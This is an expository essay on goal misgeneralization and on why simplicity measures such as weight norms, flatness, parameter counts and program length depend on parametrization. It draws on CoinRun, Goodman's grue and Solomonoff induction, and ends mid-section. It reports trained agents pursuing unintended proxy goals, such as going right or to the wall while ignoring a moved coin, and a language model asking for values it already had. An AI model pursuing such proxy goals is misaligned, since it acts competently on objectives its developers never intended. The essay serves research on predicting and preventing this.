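# Why simplicity biases depend on parametrization, and what that means for predicting learned goals

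## How training can leave a goal undetermined

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system acts competently in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that, like the intended one, fitted its training. Training data seldom single out one goal, so which of the fitting goals a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit the data equally well. This bias is usually described as a tendency towards simple solutions. But the results of common simplicity measures can change when the same learner is written in different coordinates, so predicting a learned goal from its simplicity requires accounting for the choice of coordinates, or parametrization.

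### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin moved to a random reachable spot. The agents still competently reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

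In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. So the agent met most of these coins on its way, and the small surplus could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

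"Go to the wall" fits the agents' behavior in the training levels as well as "go right" does. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going. But these agents had two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a position, and the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall. The same training had produced different proxy goals (unintended goals that earn the same reward as the intended one during training) in two parts of the same agent.

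More varied data help a good deal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. But variety doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyzed training where rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average reward is within some small margin of the best possible. They proved that if the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal make up a share of training no larger than that margin, an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can still pass as near-optimal, because it can lose at most that share of the reward. The theorem shows only that such an agent exists among the acceptable ones. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't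 cover.

The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was before answering. Their general account covers both this case and CoinRun. Two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, and which one training reaches depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Under their definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it does not store a goal internally.

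The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asked whether anyone could have predicted "go right", and guessed that an agent learns whichever successful goal takes the fewest parameters to encode. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more. Brown and Young (2026) provide some support for this reply in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained maze agents to seek objects of given colours and shapes, and found that goals learned early can persist and influence later ones. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to rest on simpler features, or on features the learner favours, or to offer reward more often than the intended goal does. Simplicity is thus one of several candidate explanations, but it is the one that seems to allow a prediction before training.

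### Three ways to measure simplicity

Inductive bias is easiest to see in a model with more adjustable weights than training examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. These settings all have the same loss, the measure of error on the training data, so the choice among them comes from the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss. In linear regression, gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps always ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, as Vardi explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). Ordinary testing may not reveal which function the method has chosen. In experiments on financial time series, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) determined which function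 a network learned even where test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

The oldest measure of simplicity for such models is the norm, or size, of the weight vector, which researchers usually compute as the root of the sum of squares (the l2 norm) or the sum of absolute values (the l1 norm). Engineers can penalize a large norm, but networks often generalize well without any penalty. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe one explanation in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. A larger network has many more minima (weight settings where no small change lowers the loss), so one of them probably lies near the starting point. If training starts near zero, a nearby minimum has a small norm. They stress that this depends on gradient descent, which searches locally, and that a method that took very large steps would have no such bias.

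Flatness is the second measure. At a flat minimum the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and at a sharp one it rises quickly. Training on small random batches of data makes the steps noisy, and noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima, so on this account training favours flat ones. Pascanu and colleagues point to SAM, an optimizer designed to seek flat minima to improve generalization. They also note a dispute over whether flatness is defined well enough to support this account, since changing coordinates can change how flat a minimum is.

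A third measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution in a stated code or programming language. The original argument for flat minima was about description length. If small errors in the weights do little harm, one can record the weights coarsely and save bits. The measure is hard to apply to goals. In English, the intended goal, "get the coin", is no longer than "go to the end". It looked longer in the forum post because the post described it as "pick up coin and go to end of level". Nobody knows in advance how long either goal is in the code that a network's weights amount to.

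### One set of functions, two labellings

A parametrization is a way of labelling a set of functions with numbers, which training adjusts. For example, suppose each function multiplies each of two inputs by its own nonnegative weight and adds the results. The functions can be labelled by their weights or by the square roots of those weights, and both labellings cover the same set of functions.

Suppose the training data is a single example, in which the inputs are 2 and 1 and the correct output is 2. Many functions fit this example.

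| Function | Weights | l2 norm of the weights | Square roots | l2 norm of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.63 | 1.10 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

Measured by its weights, A is the simpler function, and in fact no other perfect fit has a smaller norm. Measured by square roots, B is the simplest of all. The two functions are the same in both columns, and each has kept its behaviour on every input. (The reason for the reversal is that squaring the square roots gives back the weights, so a small l2 norm in the second labelling means a small l1 norm in the first.)

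The labelling also affects training. Suppose two runs of gradient descent use the same data, very small steps and the same starting function, with both weights at 0.0001 and so both square roots at 0.01. The run that adjusts the weights ends almost exactly at A. The run that adjusts the square roots ends with weights of about 0.995 and 0.01, very close to B. This happens because changing a square root by a fixed small amount changes the weight more when the root is already large, so larger weights grow faster. The first weight gets twice the push because its input is 2, so it grows much larger than the second. On a new example with inputs 0 and 1, the first run's weights give 0.4 and the second's give about 0.01.

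### What "depends on the parametrization" can mean

The example contains two different effects, and a third often goes under the same name.

Redescription means writing the same trained model in new coordinates. Describing A by the square roots of its weights, for example, changes the norm but not the behaviour. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that such changes are common in practice, as in weight normalization, which records a weight vector as a length and a direction. They explain that measures can change when the model doesn't because of an unstated metric, the rule that defines the length of a small step in parameter space. Common measures of flatness, including those built on the Hessian (the table of the loss's second derivatives), implicitly assume the Euclidean metric and fail to convert it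 when the coordinates change.

Retraining in new coordinates means running the same training rule on different parameters, such as using gradient descent to adjust the square roots of the weights instead of the weights. This can change the learned function. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this for classifiers that draw a linear boundary between two classes. It compares fully connected and convolutional networks that can each represent every linear function and no others. Under its assumptions about convergence, gradient descent on fully connected networks of any depth tends to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. On convolutional networks, it favours functions built from few frequencies, and does so more strongly as the network gets deeper.

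The solution that training finds also depends on the parameters' starting values. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2019) studied a linear model in which each weight is the product of two parameters, a close relative of the square-root example. Training leads to the fit with the smallest l1 norm when the parameters start very small, and to the fit with the smallest l2 norm when they start large. So even a complete description of the parametrization would not be enough to predict the solution.

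Changing the coordinates changes the outcome when the optimizer still measures steps in the plain Euclidean way. Kristiadi and colleagues show that if the metric is converted along with the coordinates, gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps passes through the same functions in either coordinate system. Coordinates and optimizer are largely two ways of specifying the same thing, so changing the optimizer and keeping the original coordinates can have the same effect. Pascanu and colleagues make this point about a method that replaces each weight by a power of a new parameter, so that small weights are hard to move and most of them stay near zero. They argue that rescaling each weight's update according to its current size would do the same job without new parameters.

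A symmetry is a change to the weights, within one parametrization, that leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists many examples. One can swap two hidden units along with their connections. In networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this raises the sum of the squared weights from 2 to 100.01 without changing any output. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have larger families of symmetries in their attention layers. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the chosen parameters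 and is not reliable evidence about the function.

Of these effects, only retraining in new coordinates can change which goal a system learns. In the sense that matters for CoinRun, a goal is what the agent does when the coin has moved, and redescription and symmetry preserve what the agent does on every input, including the test levels. Zhao and colleagues note that two points related by a symmetry have the same loss but can have different gradients, so training that continues from them can diverge. This does not affect an agent whose training has finished.

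Redescription and symmetry instead cause problems for predicting the learned goal. Suppose someone forecasts that an agent will learn "go right" because the networks that implement it have smaller norms, or sit in flatter minima, than those that implement "get the coin". If a rescaling can reverse that ranking without changing how either network behaves, the ranking alone cannot explain the outcome. It could still be informative if training singled out one set of coordinates, as the choice between weights and square roots did above. In a real training run, the architecture, optimizer and starting weights do this, and the code specifies all three. A forecast based on how simple a goal looks to an outside observer also depends on a choice of coordinates or language, which may have little to do with the coordinates in which the learner trains. Any prediction that uses simplicity to settle the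 learned goal therefore needs to specify what fixes the coordinates.

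## Green and grue: when the vocabulary decides the prediction

The problem of coordinates also arises in an older philosophical puzzle about the colour of emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, and people expect the next one to be green too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a rival prediction that fits the same evidence. People usually reject the rival because it is less simple, but Goodman showed that which prediction is simpler depends on the words used to state them.

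### Two pairs of colour words

Goodman picked a future time t, say the start of the year 2100, and defined two new predicates. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Every emerald examined to date is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for every emerald first examined after t.

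Some writers define grue as "green before 2000, blue afterwards", as Chart (1997) notes in *The New Riddle of Induction*, and some proposed solutions work only for that version. In that version, grue emeralds change colour at t, so one could reject the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue because stones don't change colour like that. Under Goodman's definition, no emerald has to change colour, because the ones that miners dig up after t would have been blue all along.

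The definition of "grue" mentions a time only for people who start with green and blue, so Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is the more complicated word. Someone who starts with grue and bleen has to mention a time to define "green": a green thing is one that is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. You can define each pair from the other pair plus a time, and the two definitions have exactly the same form.

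Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support extending it to new cases, and his riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that a vocabulary's familiarity makes no difference to the answer unless we are prepared to treat familiarity as relevant to what we ought to believe. But someone forecasting a learner's behaviour needs to know which predicate the learner will extend, justified or not, and the learner's vocabulary may matter a great deal to that. Most philosophers who replied to Goodman were trying to say what one ought to project, and their answers help with forecasting only so far as they also describe what some learner does.

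Richard Swinburne observed that we can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. He recommended projecting the predicate that needs no date. This advice is disputable, but it gives a sound forecast for one kind of learner. A fixed program that receives only a picture of the stone must give identical pictures identical labels, so it cannot switch from green to blue at t. If the program also receives the date, we can no longer rely on Swinburne's test to predict what it will do.

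### A straight line in two sets of coordinates

The same reversal happens with curves. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where the whole numbers from 0 to 18 wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 18 + 1 = 0. An unknown function maps each of these numbers to one of the 19. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. These observations alone don't narrow down its value at 0, because the 19^16 functions that fit them (about 288 quintillion) are split equally among the 19 possible values.

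Most people would guess y = x, which gives 0. A rival is

y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival also fits every observation. At x = 0 the product is −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so the rival gives 9. Multiplied out, the rival is y = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. It looks contrived next to y = x, much as "grue" does next to "green".

But suppose a second person uses the variable z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). In this variable the rival is z = x, and y = x becomes the cubic z = x − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

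| Input x | y = x, recorded as y | Rival, recorded as y | y = x, recorded as z | Rival, recorded as z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The variables y and z are equal at the three observed inputs, so both people have the same numbers. They also follow the same rule, which is to choose the straight line. When x is 0, the person who uses y predicts that y will be 0, while the person who uses z predicts that z will be 0 and therefore that y will be 9. Translating a chosen function from y to z only redescribes it, whereas applying the rule again in z corresponds to retraining in new coordinates.

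Ebtekar and colleagues defend the rival against the objection that whoever wrote it down had already looked at the data. They compare two families of functions: all the straight lines, y = ax + b, and all the functions y = x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each family has 361 members, exactly one of which fits the three observations. Statistical learning theory favors small families because a small family is unlikely to fit the training data by luck and then fail on new data. It gives no reason to prefer one small family over another of the same size. How someone came up with a family also doesn't affect whether it contains the true function. A person who had always worked in z would call the second family "straight lines" and would have had it in mind before seeing any data.

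A low polynomial degree is also an unreliable sign of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that outputs 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others. It takes only a few words to describe, but a learner restricted to low-degree polynomials would do very badly on it.

### Counting adjustable parameters

Graham Priest drew the general lesson in *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976): a rule that tells scientists to adopt the simplest curve can yield different predictions from the same data once they transform the variables. Two decades later this became a dispute about a widely used statistical tool. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had argued in 1994 that simplicity helps prediction, and that one can measure the simplicity of a family of curves by its number of adjustable parameters, the numbers one is free to tune. They relied on a theorem of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which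 leads to the score

AIC = 2K − 2 ln L.

Here K is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the best-fitting member of the family assigns to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score.

In *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution* (1997), Scott DeVito objected that the parameter count K is a matter of convention. "All emeralds are grue" contains a parameter, the time t, when stated in terms of green and blue, while "all emeralds are green" contains none. In terms of grue and bleen, the green hypothesis has the parameter instead. Akaike's score would then favour green in one language and grue in the other. DeVito also showed that a change of variables can turn straight lines into parabolas and certain parabolas into straight lines.

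Forster's reply, in *Model Selection in Science* (1999), is mostly convincing. A parameter is adjustable only if changing it picks out a different member of the family. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", with t fixed at 2100, are each a single hypothesis, so K, the number of adjustable parameters, is zero for both in either language. If t is left free, observations made before t can't be used to estimate it, so Akaike's theorem, which concerns errors in estimating parameters from data, doesn't apply. In general, K represents a quantity in the theorem that doesn't depend on how one describes the families. For example, if a transformation turns the family of all straight lines into a family of curves, the new family still has two adjustable parameters.

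The modulo-19 example shows a limit of this defence. The straight lines and the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have two adjustable parameters. As Forster said, the count is the same whether we use y or z, so it gives no reason to prefer one family over the other. Forster agreed with DeVito that Akaike's criterion doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. Someone still has to decide which families to compare, and that decision depends on the choice of variables.

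Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, doubts that counting parameters measures simplicity. One can count two parameters in ab/r², or treat the product ab as a single number and count one, as in a/r². But if a and b are the masses of two bodies, as in Newton's law of gravity, merging them discards a physical distinction just to lower the count. Biologists also fit the growth of salmon with two formulas that have two parameters each but do not look equally simple. Bonk suggests that scientists call a type of function simple when it has often worked before. Electrical engineers, for example, find sines and cosines simple because these functions have worked so well for them. On this view, any function could have come to seem simple if nature and the history of science had been different.

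### Habit and natural selection

Bonk compares this account to Goodman's own solution, entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected it, or another predicate that applies to the same things. "Green" has a long record of projection and "grue" has none, so when the two conflict, Goodman tells us to project "green". Entrenchment depends on how people have used predicates, not on the form of their definitions, so the symmetry between the definitions doesn't affect it.

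Entrenchment is a plausible description of people, and it predicts that a community will mostly keep using the categories it has used. The artificial counterpart would be a learner's earlier training, and Brown and Young's finding that goals learned early can persist in maze agents fits this idea. But a network with random starting weights has projected nothing yet, so entrenchment cannot explain its first choice. A good record also doesn't justify the habit on its own, because until t every success of "green" is equally a success of "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner treats each past problem as one observation and tries to infer what kind of problem comes next, every possible next problem is consistent with the same number of ways the whole series could go. The learner therefore needs a bias about series of problems before it can learn anything about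 them from experience.

Willard Van Orman Quine looked to biology for the source of that bias. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that humans and other animals have an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that green emeralds seem to us to belong together in a way that grue ones don't, since two grue emeralds may differ in colour. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, Quine attributes this sense to natural selection to the extent that it matches regularities in nature. The sense changes as a person grows up, and in science, standards of similarity drawn from theory replace it.

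Selection can explain why creatures have a sense of similarity that worked in the past, but, like habit, it doesn't explain why that sense would work on new cases. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born to compute one of the functions in modulo-19 arithmetic. Each day brings one input x, and only creatures that give the correct answer, y = x, survive. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have answered those inputs correctly. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen gets a new input right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if some functions were more common in the original population, for example those that simple physical circuits can compute (an idea related to the theory of shortest programs).

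This matters less for forecasting than for justification. We can use Quine's account to predict what a creature will project if we can measure its sense of similarity independently, for example by testing which shapes it treats alike. But the account's success with people doesn't show that it applies to neural networks. Networks have no evolutionary history, and we need experiments to find out whether they come to share human concepts through training.

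### Natural properties and convex regions

David Lewis held that green is more natural than grue, whatever language anyone speaks. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that a few properties are perfectly natural, such as those that fundamental physics describes, and that other properties are more natural the more directly they can be defined from these. He also argued that when two sets of beliefs and desires would explain a creature's behaviour equally well, the correct interpretation is the one that credits it with the more natural ones, such as the belief that emeralds are green rather than grue.

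This could help someone decide how to describe the goal of an agent whose behaviour is already fully known, but we can't use it to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves. The naturalness of a property can affect training only through the data, architecture and optimizer. An engineer could build a learner that works in z, and it would still fit straight lines in z even if y were the more natural quantity.

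In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), Peter Gärdenfors gave a geometric account of naturalness. He represented things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and proposed that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If hue is a scale from 0 to 1, with green below 0.5 and blue above, and the date of first examination is another dimension, then green is a convex band covering all dates. Grue occupies the lower half of the hue scale before t and the upper half after, and this region is not convex. A stone with hue 0.1 examined one year before t is grue, and so is a stone with hue 0.6 examined nine years after t. But a fifth of the way along the line between them is a stone with hue 0.2 examined one year after t, which is green and not grue.

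But straightness depends on the coordinates. Suppose a new scale agrees with hue for stones examined before t and equals 1 minus hue for the rest. On this scale, grue is the straight band and green is the region broken in two. Gärdenfors accepted that convexity is relative to a space, and looked to perception and its evolution to supply the dimensions. We can then use his proposal to predict what a learner will project, but only if we know which dimensions the learner uses.

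### Counterfactuals and changes of mind

In *Grue* (1975), Frank Jackson denied that grue is a defective predicate and compared the case to lobsters. A diner has seen only red lobsters, but knows that they wouldn't have been red if nobody had cooked them. So the diner shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red. Similarly, the examined emeralds wouldn't have been grue if nobody had examined them before t, because they would still have been green. Their being grue therefore doesn't support the claim that unexamined emeralds are grue.

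The argument assumes that the emeralds would have stayed green. A person who thought in terms of grue and bleen might insist that they would have stayed grue, and nothing observed before t contradicts that. Jackson's rule is still sensible advice for people who already have plenty of ordinary knowledge, but CoinRun shows that it may have little bearing on what a learner does. Going right earned a reward in training only because the coin was on the right, so under Jackson's rule an agent that knew this shouldn't expect a reward for going right once the coin moves. The actual agents had never seen the coin moved, and they went right anyway.

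In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Norton argues that the symmetry between green and grue holds only in contrived circumstances, such as an imaginary world with hardly any facts besides the colours of emeralds, or one in which all of science has been rewritten in grue-like terms. After that rewriting, the green and grue hypotheses describe the same physical facts, and one shouldn't expect any account of induction to separate them. In real life, the connections between the colour of emeralds and the rest of optics and chemistry break the symmetry. A trained network is in a similar position, because its architecture and input format break the symmetry whether or not its designers intended this. This explains why a given network has a definite bias, but not what that bias is.

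In *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999), Oliver Schulte obtained a mathematical result that doesn't depend on the choice of words. Schulte asked how an inquirer should conjecture if it must eventually settle on the truth and wants to retract as few conjectures as possible in the worst case. Suppose that emeralds turn up one at a time, and that either all of them are green or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. An inquirer that starts with "all green" has to change its mind at most once, when a blue emerald appears. An inquirer that starts with "grue, with the switch at the hundredth emerald" may have to change twice. If the hundredth emerald and those after it are green, it must eventually switch to "all green", and a later blue emerald may force it to change again.

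Translating these possibilities into grue and bleen leaves the number of retractions unchanged, so "all green" keeps its advantage in any vocabulary. But that advantage depends on which possibilities the inquirer takes seriously. If the list instead contained "all grue", with the switch fixed at 2100, and every sequence that is grue up to some point and bleen from then on, the same reasoning would recommend starting with "all grue". Schulte's result is also about what an inquirer ought to do given a particular aim. Gradient descent lowers a loss that does not count changes of mind, so the theorem does not predict which solution it will reach.

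### A coin that is sometimes a wall

The same construction works in CoinRun. Suppose "woin" means the coin in levels of the original design, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and the end wall in all other levels. Suppose "call" means the end wall in levels of the original design and the coin in all others. Someone who starts with woin and call has to define the coin as the woin in levels of the original design and the call elsewhere, so for them "get the coin" is the goal with an exception built in.

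Suppose a simple agent receives two numbers, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end wall, and training always makes it rely on the first number. After training, it will go to the coin, wherever the coin is. Now suppose the engineer instead supplies the distance to the woin and the distance to the call. In every training level these are the same two numbers in the same order, so training produces identical weights. When the coin moves, this agent goes to the wall. As with y and z, nothing in the training record distinguishes the two cases, so we have to look at how the inputs encode new levels.

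The real CoinRun agents received images, in which a coin looks the same wherever it is. This gives some reason to expect that they would not learn a goal like "get the woin", which requires telling one type of level from another. It helps much less in predicting whether they would learn "get the coin" or "go right". "Coin" and "right" are both ordinary, entrenched words, and neither contains a hidden exception for new levels. A reply that rules out grue can therefore leave open which of these two goals the agents would learn.

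## Shortest programs and the choice of programming language

Another way to compare "get the coin" with "go right" is to measure the length of the shortest computer program that expresses each goal. These lengths depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much they can differ between languages. The limit is useful for long strings of data, but it is usually far too loose to rank two goals.

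### From program length to probability

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if it receives the right instructions first. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s on a universal machine U is

K_U(s) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output s.

A short program can print a string of a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. A string can also encode a goal, for example as the text of a procedure that takes a picture of a CoinRun level and returns a reward.

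In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned program lengths into probabilities. Suppose each bit of U's program is chosen by a fair coin toss. A particular program of n bits then has probability 2^−n, so a short program is much more likely than a long one. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that U's output begins with the sequence x. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction.

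M is equivalent to a weighted average of all the predictors that programs can express, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that such averages perform well. The average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that a predictor with weight w gives it. If we measure loss as −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, the average loses at most −log₂ w bits more than that predictor, however long the sequence is. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^−1000, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that predictor.

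No real learner can carry out this method exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A simple program can generate such a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem only because no program can compute its predictions.

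### The invariance theorem

Suppose V is another universal machine. An interpreter for V is a string that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. If the shortest interpreter has c bits, then for every string s,

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c.

The proof puts the interpreter in front of the shortest program for s on V. On U, the combined program simulates V and outputs s. It has K_V(s) + c bits, so the shortest program for s on U has at most that many. Exchanging U and V gives the bound in the other direction. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on s. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proved a version of this in the 1960s, and Hutter notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that many people date the field from it.

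The ranking of two goals depends on the difference between their program lengths, which may be small. Suppose the shortest program for "go right" is 400 bits long on U, the shortest for "get the coin" is 430, and the interpreters between U and V are 1,000 bits long in each direction. On V, "go right" could be up to 1,000 bits longer than on U and "get the coin" could be shorter, which could reverse the ranking. The theorem guarantees the same ranking on V only if the gap on U, here 30 bits, exceeds the sum of the two interpreter lengths, here 2,000 bits.

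A ranking can also change without such long interpreters. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes a machine rigged to favour one string s. If its program is the single bit 0, it outputs s. If its program starts with 1, it passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine. The rigged machine is still universal, since it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit. If s is the text "get the coin", this goal now has a one-bit program, while "go right" has one of 401 bits. A machine can be rigged this way for any goal that can be written down.

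In ordinary prediction, more data makes up for a poor choice of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. But training data that fits both goals equally well can't make up for a poor choice of machine. If each goal gets a weight of 2^−K, the odds in the example are 2^30 (about a billion) to one in favour of "go right" on U, and 2^400 to one in favour of "get the coin" on the rigged machine. Training on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not change either set of odds.

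Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, whichever machines they use, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, even with unlimited data, though these sequences are not computable. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a more practical problem. Defenders of the method can say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. They must therefore accept either a method that depends on the choice of language or one that nobody can use.

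### When the learner has to act

The choice of machine does more harm to a learner that chooses its own actions. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses a universal prior over possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem.

Their main example is the "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing. It favours an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. A universal prior can give this environment any share of the weight short of all of it. If it gets 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, the expected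 reward from breaking the rule is at most 1/101, because only the usual mixture could still give any reward. AIXI will then obey the rule whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Experience can't correct this belief, because while the agent follows the rule, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows the rule and averages 1/3 per bit, while an agent that guessed by tossing a coin would average 1/2. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that more exploration helps. One option is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs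 and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

The CoinRun agents are not AIXI, but their training likewise did nothing to correct whatever they initially favoured about a moved coin.

### The search for a natural machine

Requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and an ordinary reference machine would not reliably exclude contrived machines. Leike and Hutter calculated the interpreter lengths for the dogmatic prior, and they can be small. With the numbers above, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the rule and the weights, which takes few bits if the rule is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also depends on the choice of reference machine.

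Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate the rigged one. This suggests that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller therefore studied a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of its program, it processes the rest as some machine would process a whole program, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk follows that bit. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights for averaging over all machines.

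Müller proved that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of machines in which the walk passes from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28.9% chance of following the chain forever.

A second proof explains the failure better. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every machine, so that each prints 01000 wherever it used to print 10111, and so on for all strings. This doesn't affect which machines imitate which, so the averaged probability of a string must equal that of its new label. Different relabellings can send any string to infinitely many others, so all of these would need the same probability. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, every string would have probability zero.

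Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on programming language must fail, because the objects that strings describe can always be renamed. For example, someone recording the state of a gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the resulting strings can have different complexities. The theorems cover only Müller's own method, and the argument that every other attempt must fail is informal but persuasive. It also applies to goals, since replacing "coin" and "wall" with "woin" and "call" was a renaming of this kind.

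Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, suggests using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Özkural's proposal might give everyone the same complexity for a given message, but a forecaster would still need a reason to think that training favours goals that small physical machines can compute.

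### Goals and planning errors

Even if everyone agreed on a language, we could not tell what an agent wants from program length. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divided the explanation of an agent's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases and mistakes, that turns a reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, gives the agent's actual policy.

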